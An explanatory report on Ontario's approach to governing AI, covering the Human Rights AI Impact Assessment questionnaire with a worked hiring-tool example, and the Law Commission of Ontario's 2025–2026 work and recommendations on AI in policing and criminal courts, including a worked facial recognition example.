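The month the bill passed, the LCO and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) published the *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024), or HRIA, which *Accountable AI* had proposed. The HRIA is a voluntary questionnaire for public and private organisations. The LCO describes it as the first such tool based specifically on Canadian human rights law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the HRIA defines an AI system broadly, in a way that appears to include algorithms generally.

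The commissions recommend that technologists, lawyers, human rights experts and community advocates answer the questions together. They should do so when the idea first comes up, before outsiders get access to the system, within 90 days of a material change, and every year.

Questions 1 to 4 cover the system's purpose. The organisation describes what the system does, ranks its objectives, identifies who could benefit or suffer, and explains why it needs AI. These answers matter later, when the organisation has to show that no less harmful method would work.

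**High risk (questions 5 to 13).** Question 5 is whether the system makes a decision, or provides information or a score that may influence one. The next four concern the setting and the technology, such as employment, policing, biometrics or behaviour tracking. A "yes" to question 5 and to any of those four makes the system high-risk. A history of discrimination in the field, or a possible effect on a historically disadvantaged group, also makes it high-risk. If none of this applies, the organisation can stop and reassess later.

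**Differential treatment (questions 14 to 19).** Before using the finished system, the organisation tests whether results differ by a ground that human rights law protects, such as race, sex or disability, and whether the system relies on a proxy for one. Postal codes can stand in for race, and gaps in work history can stand in for sex. No set percentage makes a difference unlawful, but the pattern must be significant and more than chance. An organisation that lacks the data to test should consider acting as if it had found a problem.

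Questions 20 to 22 cover whether the law permits the difference in treatment. A program to help a disadvantaged group may treat people differently. Otherwise, the organisation has to consider whether the difference harms anyone and whether it has a justifiable reason for it. To justify the difference, it needs evidence that changing or dropping the system would cause undue hardship, judged by health, safety and cost. Organisations have to bear some hardship, and a large employer has to bear more than a small one.

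Questions 23 to 26 cover accommodation. People who cannot use the system because of a disability, or for cultural or religious reasons, may need another way to get the same service. The organisation also has to consider children's interests and test for harm to children.

The answers place the system in one of six categories:

| Category | Finding | Main recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not high-risk | Reassess yearly and after a meaningful change |
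| II | Sensitive setting, but no influence on decisions | Monitor for changes in the system or its use |
| III | High-risk, with no differential treatment found | Keep testing and take the listed mitigation steps |
| IV | High-risk, but the organisation cannot test properly | Act as if treatment differs, and improve the testing |
| V | Differential treatment within a legal exception | Keep auditing, with legal and human rights advice |
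| VI | Differential treatment with no clear justification | Consider limiting or abandoning the system; take every mitigation step |

The second part of the HRIA has 33 questions on mitigation. They cover who is responsible for human rights problems, what the organisation discloses, the quality of its data, whether it can explain the results, and whether it consulted the people affected. The last group covers independent audits and attempts to remove bias, and requires the organisation to name the measure of fairness it used and defend that choice. The developers of the American bail tools also had to choose a measure of fairness. The HRIA does not prescribe one, and the commissions warn that passing a statistical test does not replace legal analysis.

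### Why a privacy assessment would miss the problem

A privacy assessment examines whether an organisation may collect personal information and how it will protect that information, while a security assessment examines whether someone could steal the information or disrupt the system. A hiring tool could pass both and still reject women at twice the rate of men.

The aims can also conflict. An employer that never asks applicants about race or disability protects their privacy but cannot easily test for discrimination on those grounds. The HRIA encourages organisations to consider collecting the missing data, and warns that privacy law is no defence to a human rights violation.

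Lindsay and Thomas explain that the commissions concentrated on discrimination partly because other assessments already covered privacy and security, and partly because the commissions wanted a tool that suited private companies, which the Charter does not bind. As a result, the HRIA leaves out much of what people mean by human rights. For example, police facial recognition might work equally well on every face and still threaten freedom of association. The HRIA mentions such dangers but does not assess them.

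Bill 194's amendments to the privacy statute require provincial institutions to prepare a written privacy assessment before they collect personal information, unless regulations provide otherwise. The bill has no equivalent requirement for human rights.

### A constructed example: screening job applicants

A hypothetical delivery company in Hamilton expects 1,000 applications for supervisor jobs. It wants software to rank them and send the top 200 to a recruiter, who will choose whom to interview. The purpose is to save the recruiter's time, and the people at risk are good candidates whose applications the recruiter never sees.

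The recruiter makes the final choice, but the ranking influences it, so the answer to question 5 is still "yes". Employment is a listed setting, so the tool is high-risk and the company has to continue the assessment. If the software only booked interviews for people the recruiter had already chosen, the answer would be "no" and the tool would fall into category II, where monitoring is the main task.

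The company tests the software on last year's applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. It selects 150 men (25 per cent) and 50 women (12.5 per cent), a gap far too large to be explained by chance. The software takes points off for any break in employment longer than six months, which affects more women because they more often take time off to care for children. The answers to questions 15 and 16 are therefore "yes". If the company had not recorded applicants' sex, it would be in category IV and should take much the same precautions.

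The tool is not part of a program to help a disadvantaged group, and losing an interview is clearly a harm. The company could drop the rule about employment breaks at little cost, so it cannot show undue hardship. The tool therefore discriminates without legal justification and belongs in category VI.

The form is confusing at this point. Its instructions for category VI require a "no" to question 21, on whether the system causes harm, while a "yes" is enough for category V, the legal exceptions. Read literally, the instructions would move the company into the safer category if it admitted that its system causes harm. The explanation beside question 21 contradicts this, since it treats differences that harm nobody as probably not discriminatory. A note under question 22 has a similar error, and suggests that treatment without a justifiable reason is likely not discrimination. The company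 should follow the legal explanations and get advice.

The company removes the rule and tests the software again. The software now selects 120 men and 80 women, or 20 per cent of each. If the company finds no other disparity or proxy, the software moves to category III, and the company must keep testing it.

The company still has to address accommodation. If the application includes a timed online test that does not work with a screen reader, a blind applicant needs another way to apply. The accommodation answers do not affect which of the six categories applies, so a company that looked only at its category could miss a violation.

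### Whether a voluntary assessment is enough

Nobody checks the Hamilton company's answers, so it could stop at question 5 by claiming that the recruiter makes all the decisions, or file away a bad result without acting on it. The Backgrounder quotes critics who fear that such exercises become "a fake self-assessment". Lindsay and Thomas add that an assessment does not oblige anyone to make changes, that no single questionnaire suits both policing and banking, and that a system can change after its assessment.

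The argument for the HRIA is that dropping a scoring rule before launch is much easier than compensating rejected applicants afterwards. The LCO's consultations also found widespread inexperience with human rights law, so some organisations may discriminate because nobody thought to check. A questionnaire can help these organisations, but it does little to stop those acting in bad faith.

The Human Rights Code applies whether or not a company completes the assessment, though it usually operates through a complaint after the harm has occurred. The HRIA states that using it gives no protection from liability. Companies had asked for a certificate they could rely on if someone challenged their system. Human rights experts opposed this because the law depends too much on the facts of each case, and the LCO agreed.

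The best local evidence on voluntary measures is unfavourable, since Ontario's voluntary catalogue of government algorithms listed the same eight tools in June 2024 as in March 2021. Lindsay and Thomas hope that developers will become as familiar with human rights as with privacy, which many consider long before a formal assessment. But privacy assessments are often compulsory, so the comparison supports requiring human rights assessments by law more than it supports leaving them voluntary.

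The LCO agrees that a purely voluntary HRIA is not enough. It wants federal and provincial legislation to require a human rights assessment, with the detailed questions set out in standards that each sector can adapt. High-risk systems would need external review and some government oversight, and public bodies would have to publish at least a summary. The LCO is less certain about disclosure by private companies. Some businesses warned that having to publish problems, even ones already fixed, would discourage them from looking for problems.

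### Who has taken up the tool

Official references to the HRIA are easier to find than evidence of what it has changed. Law Times' *Ontario Human Rights Commission 2024–25 annual report touches upon AI impact assessments* describes one such reference, in which the OHRC was reporting on its own work. In January 2026, the OHRC and the privacy commissioner released joint principles on how public institutions should design, use and eventually retire AI systems, according to Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026). Because the OHRC worked on both the principles and the HRIA, any resemblance between them is poor evidence that the HRIA has had influence beyond the bodies that created it.

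Four months after publication, Lindsay and Thomas confidently predicted that large organisations would build the questions into their existing compliance procedures. Organisations do not have to file a completed assessment with anyone, so neither commission has an automatic way to learn how many have used the questions or whether any changed a system as a result.

### The lapsed federal bill and the 2025 submission

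The federal government had also planned AI legislation. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have required developers of "high-impact" systems to identify and reduce possible harm and biased results. In 2023 the responsible minister proposed seven classes of such systems, including those used in hiring, health care, courts and policing. The bill would have applied to government systems only indirectly, and it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

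That October, the federal government held a 30-day consultation on a new national AI strategy. The Law Commission of Ontario's *National Sprint on Canada’s AI Strategy* (2025) made four recommendations. The first was a statute for federal public-sector AI, with much the same duties the LCO had been proposing since 2021. The others were a commitment to address AI in criminal justice, a plan to build human rights and procedural fairness into systems from the start, and public consultation on which uses to prohibit or classify as high-risk. The LCO judged the Federal Directive, the lapsed bill and EDSTA all inadequate.

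It argued partly on economic grounds, saying that adoption and investment depend on trust. It cited a KPMG study in which only 34 per cent of Canadians trusted AI systems, one of the lowest figures among the countries surveyed. The figure does not show that a statute would increase that trust.

Some federal work on these subjects had begun before the submission. Lindsay and Thomas reported that the Treasury Board's fourth review of the Federal Directive was considering bans on certain AI systems. Such a ban would not apply to Ontario's ministries or the Hamilton company. Canada had also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with their human rights obligations.

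## AI in policing and criminal courts: the work of 2025 and 2026

Neither EDSTA nor the lapsed federal bill has placed any AI duty on a police service or a criminal court. In April 2025 the LCO published issue papers about that gap and opened consultations on them. *Introduction and Summary* (Thomas and Fritsch, 2025) sets out the project's questions and leaves the answers to a final report, which the LCO released on October 22, 2026. Ryan Fritsch, an LCO lawyer, led the project. The other authors included defence and legal aid lawyers, a provincial justice official and an adviser to the privacy commissioner.

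### What the issue papers found

No law requires Canadian police to disclose the AI they use, so any list of their systems is probably incomplete. Thomas and Fritsch report that Toronto police use licence-plate readers and a facial recognition program called NeoFace Reveal, and that police in Vancouver and Calgary have reportedly used or tested predictive policing. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, used Clearview AI, which searches a huge collection of photographs copied from the internet. In 2021 privacy commissioners found that Clearview and the RCMP had broken privacy law. The RCMP says it has stopped using the service.

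Facial recognition software turns the measurements of a face, such as the distance between the eyes, into a numerical "faceprint". It compares this with the faceprints in a database, scores each pair for similarity, and lists everyone above a threshold. The danger depends on whose photographs are in the database and whether the search is done live or after the event. A live search of a street affects everyone who walks down it, whereas people whom police have arrested before are the ones affected when booking photographs are searched after a robbery.

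In their paper on bail and sentencing, D'Andrea and Christian found no AI-enabled risk tools in Canada's system. Paula Thompson of the Ministry of the Attorney General and the defence lawyer Eric Neubauer wrote the Law Commission of Ontario's *AI at Trial and on Appeal* (2025), which covers the next stage. Summing up the series, Thomas and Fritsch questioned whether agencies and courts could apply consistent rules on disclosure, reliability and testing for bias.

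The last paper, the Law Commission of Ontario's *AI and Systemic Oversight Mechanisms in Criminal Justice* (2025), deals with problems that may never come up at trial. Police can invade the privacy of people they never charge, and those people have no trial at which to object. It finds too little access to remedies, no independent oversight body and a narrow understanding of privacy in current law.

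Across all the papers, the LCO and its authors concluded that existing law has many strengths but no comprehensive framework for AI in criminal justice.

### Two policies for 53 police services

Ontario has 53 police services. As of April 2025, Thomas and Fritsch could identify only two with dedicated AI policies, Toronto and Durham.

The Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, introduced its policy in February 2022. The LCO had made an extensive submission to the board's public consultation in 2021, and Thomas and Fritsch believe that the board adopted many of its suggestions. The policy sorts technology into five levels of risk:

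| Level | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Extreme (the police may not adopt it) | Mass surveillance; predicting whether a person or group will offend; no qualified human involved |
| High | Facial recognition; identifying people for arrest, detention or questioning; suggesting where to send officers |
| Moderate | Systems whose bias or errors the human operator may have trouble noticing |
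| Low | Other systems that help officers make administrative decisions about the public |
| Minimal | Everything else |

This policy bans systems that forecast who will commit crimes. Systems that forecast where crime will happen seem to fit better in its high-risk category, which covers technology the police may adopt after more assessment. Thomas and Fritsch are therefore only partly right to describe predictive policing as an "Extreme Risk" technology under the policy.

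The police also rate the risk of their own systems. In January 2024 the board disclosed five that used AI. The police had rated facial recognition high-risk and the other four, including two licence-plate readers and a fingerprint system, low-risk. The Ontario Human Rights Commission and the privacy commissioner objected to these ratings. The police had acknowledged that such technologies could help identify people for arrest, which is one of the policy's tests for high risk.

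The Durham Regional Police Services Board adopted a shorter policy in October 2024. It rules out technology that poses "a serious risk of harm or bias" but has no risk categories or list of banned uses, so its effect depends largely on what the police consider serious.

The remaining 51 services could have bought live facial recognition without following any AI policy. The RCMP's own program for reviewing new technology had evaluated 28 tools by September 2024, but Thomas and Fritsch found no detailed list of prohibited uses or risk categories in what it had published.

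### The consultations

The LCO accepted written submissions until July 7, 2025, according to Law360 Canada's *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI in criminal justice*, and hoped to finish by early 2026. It also held two roundtables, one in Toronto, recorded in its *AI Evidence in Criminal Justice* (2025), and one in Vancouver, recorded in its *Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). The Toronto report warns readers not to treat any opinion in it as a consensus, and both reports separate the discussion from the LCO's own conclusions.

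The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) heard from more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The LCO's *Project Overview* describes "broad consensus" on the need for clear legal standards, meaningful oversight and safeguards. People who share that view may still disagree about whether police should have live facial recognition.

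The project's advisory committee included a Toronto police official, staff from the two provincial justice ministries, Legal Aid Ontario and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. Their membership is poor evidence of how those organisations view the recommendations, because the 2025 papers carried a disclaimer that the findings did not necessarily represent the committee's views, and lending staff did not commit the ministries to anything.

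### The 29 recommendations

The final report's recommendations fall into six groups:

| Group | Main proposal | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (1–3) | Common guidance for police, prosecutors, courts, defence lawyers and legal aid | The province |
| Legislation (4–9) | Binding minimum rules, in EDSTA or a companion statute | The provincial legislature |
| Risk management (10–15) | Risk categories, uses and measures to reduce harm | The province |
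| Oversight (16–20) | A public registry, standard risk assessments and purchasing rules | A new supervisory body, with existing agencies filling in until it exists |
| Evidence (21–24) | Rules for evidence that AI created or enhanced | A joint federal-provincial committee, which would recommend them |
| Access to justice (25–29) | Money, training and expertise, especially for the defence | The Ministry of the Attorney General and Legal Aid Ontario |

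The Law Commission of Ontario's proposed framework covers more than police because other parts of the criminal justice system already use AI. CBA National Magazine reports that Canadian prosecutors may use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot for research and legal memos, and that courts have used AI to help write judgments. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) lists disclosure, impact assessments, continuous auditing and guarantees of judicial independence among the framework's main elements.

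The LCO wants legislation as well because a policy is easy to withdraw. In the United States, for example, the White House budget office set detailed rules for federal agencies in 2024, which covered facial recognition, crime forecasting and many other criminal justice tools. The Trump administration rescinded the rules in January 2025. A later government can also repeal a statute, but only through the legislature.

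The Ontario statute would begin with a preamble that applies a precautionary principle to AI systems. Under such a principle, uncertainty about a possible harm generally does not justify failing to guard against it. But a preamble mainly helps judges interpret a statute, so the principle would have little effect on police purchases unless later sections turned it into duties.

Legislation would make the risk categories mandatory, though even a ban can be complicated. The European Union's AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding abducted people, preventing an imminent threat to life and identifying suspects in serious crimes. Police who rely on an exception need authorisation and must assess the effect on fundamental rights. With so many exceptions, the ban works more like a licensing system, and its strictness depends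 on whoever grants the authorisations.

Until Ontario creates the new supervisory body, much of the work of overseeing police AI would go to two existing watchdogs. The Inspector General of Policing monitors whether police services and their boards comply with provincial policing law, and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency handles public complaints about police. Under the proposed statute, both would receive reports on AI, and the public would get an annual account of how police use it.

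Neither watchdog oversees prosecutors or judges. The LCO would give interim duties to other institutions too. But a provincial body that told judges which software they could use when deciding cases might interfere with judicial independence, so the courts would probably have to supervise much of their own use of it.

Ontario cannot write the rules on AI evidence in criminal cases alone, because criminal procedure is a federal responsibility. The LCO therefore proposed a joint committee to consult on basic safeguards and recommend them. Governments and the bodies that make court rules would then have to adopt them.

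The LCO had examined one kind of AI evidence in a 2021 case study on software that interprets DNA samples from several people mixed together. Such software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the sample is 1,000 times more probable if the accused contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. People can easily mistake this for odds of 1,000 to 1 that the accused was there. If, before testing, 10,000 people were equally likely to have left the DNA, a ratio of 1,000 would mean odds of about 1 to 10 that it came from the accused. Courts need rules on both whether the software calculated the ratio properly and how a witness may explain it.

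Civil cases are simpler because the province controls procedure in its civil courts. The LCO made a separate submission on AI evidence in those cases in September 2025, about a year before the Civil Rules Committee's draft rules of late 2026.

The LCO asked the Ministry of the Attorney General to give Legal Aid Ontario more money for cases with AI evidence. Legal Aid would also set up a centre to train defence lawyers, research the technology and support test cases. Legal Aid would benefit from this proposal, and its lawyers co-wrote two of the issue papers. The proposal is still sensible, because one centre could learn how a program works and share that knowledge with hundreds of lawyers.

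### A constructed example: a facial recognition match

A hypothetical police service in a mid-sized Ontario city has no AI policy and wants software to search its 100,000 booking photographs. Today it could buy the software without telling the public, although privacy and human rights law would still apply.

Under the LCO's proposals, the police service would first complete a standard risk assessment, follow the purchasing rules and enter the system in the public registry (recommendations 16 to 20). The risk framework (recommendations 10 to 15) would determine the system's category and the precautions required for that category. Suppose testing shows that, at the police's chosen threshold, the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons.

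A man then robs a shop, and police compare a picture from its camera with the database. Although the error rate is low, they should expect 100,000 comparisons to produce about ten false matches to innocent people, even if the robber has never been arrested and has no photograph there.

The database also affects who is falsely matched. Even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, a racial group that makes up 5 per cent of the city but 20 per cent of the booking photographs will supply about two of the ten false matches in each search. If the photographs reflected the population, the group would supply about one false match in every two searches.

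Daniel, who was arrested once years ago, is at the top of the list. An officer puts his photograph in a lineup, the shop clerk picks him, and police arrest him. The software chose Daniel because he looks like the robber, so the clerk could easily make the same mistake, even though the clerk's choice seems to confirm the match independently.

The risk framework could require more of police before an arrest. New York City's police policy, which Thomas and Fritsch discuss, treats a match as a lead that cannot by itself establish probable cause. That rule would help Daniel only if police also had to look for evidence that did not depend on his appearance, such as his phone's location at the time.

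The prosecutor has a constitutional duty to disclose relevant information to the defence, but might not know about the search. Unlike Toronto, Daniel's city has no policy requiring police to tell the prosecutor when AI may have influenced a charge. The evidence rules (21 to 24) would cover investigations as well as trials, so they could require police to record the search, the threshold and the other people on the list.

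At trial, the prosecutor might call the clerk as a witness and never mention the software. A rule on admitting AI evidence would then not help Daniel, because the prosecutor would not have offered any. His lawyer needs to know about the search and find someone who can explain the ten false matches to the judge. Legal Aid's new centre (25 to 29) could help with the explanation.

Even if the judge acquits Daniel, he may already have lost his job. He could complain about the officers, but the threshold would stay the same unless somebody examined the system. The annual report on police AI might reveal other arrests like his if the police had to count them.

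### Leaving it to courts and police

Ontario could instead let judges deal with these problems as they arise. Canadian courts have handled breath tests, DNA, phone tracking and aerial surveillance. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Justice Atlas Canada* notes that evidence, privacy and Charter law already apply to AI in court, and that judges have heard cases about facial recognition and faked recordings or images. Judges also rule on the facts of actual cases, whereas a legislature has to guess what the technology will do.

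The LCO mainly replies, as it did in 2022, that few people could afford to bring a challenge. Thomas and Fritsch also note that people accept plea deals under pressure. If Daniel pleaded guilty to get out of jail sooner, no judge would rule on the software.

Breath testing supports the LCO's side more than it first appears to, because the Criminal Code sets out how police may use the machines, how technicians certify them and when a court may admit the results. An accused person therefore does not have to start a scientific debate in every impaired-driving case. The comparison is limited, though, because a breath-testing machine measures one substance and a laboratory can check it against a known sample. The accuracy of a facial recognition search varies with the picture, the database and the threshold, so certifying the software would do less to establish that a particular result is reliable.

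The other option is to let police govern themselves. Toronto's board had a detailed policy more than two years before Ontario passed any law on public-sector AI, and a local board can respond to local concerns. Thomas and Fritsch praised the policy but pointed out that nobody can enforce it in court, no independent body reviews compliance, and it covers only one city. Fritsch told CBA National Magazine that self-governance models exist, "but we need more comprehensive, coherent policies."

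Local control can work when people know what their police are using. CBA National Magazine reports that more than 50 American cities cancelled licences with Flock Safety, a company that supplies licence-plate cameras, in 2026, although no national law required them to. But about 140,000 of these cameras were in use in the United States by then, so many residents had objected only after the cameras were up. A city council has to know about a system before it can reject it, so for Ontario this is a stronger argument for the public registry than for any particular ban.
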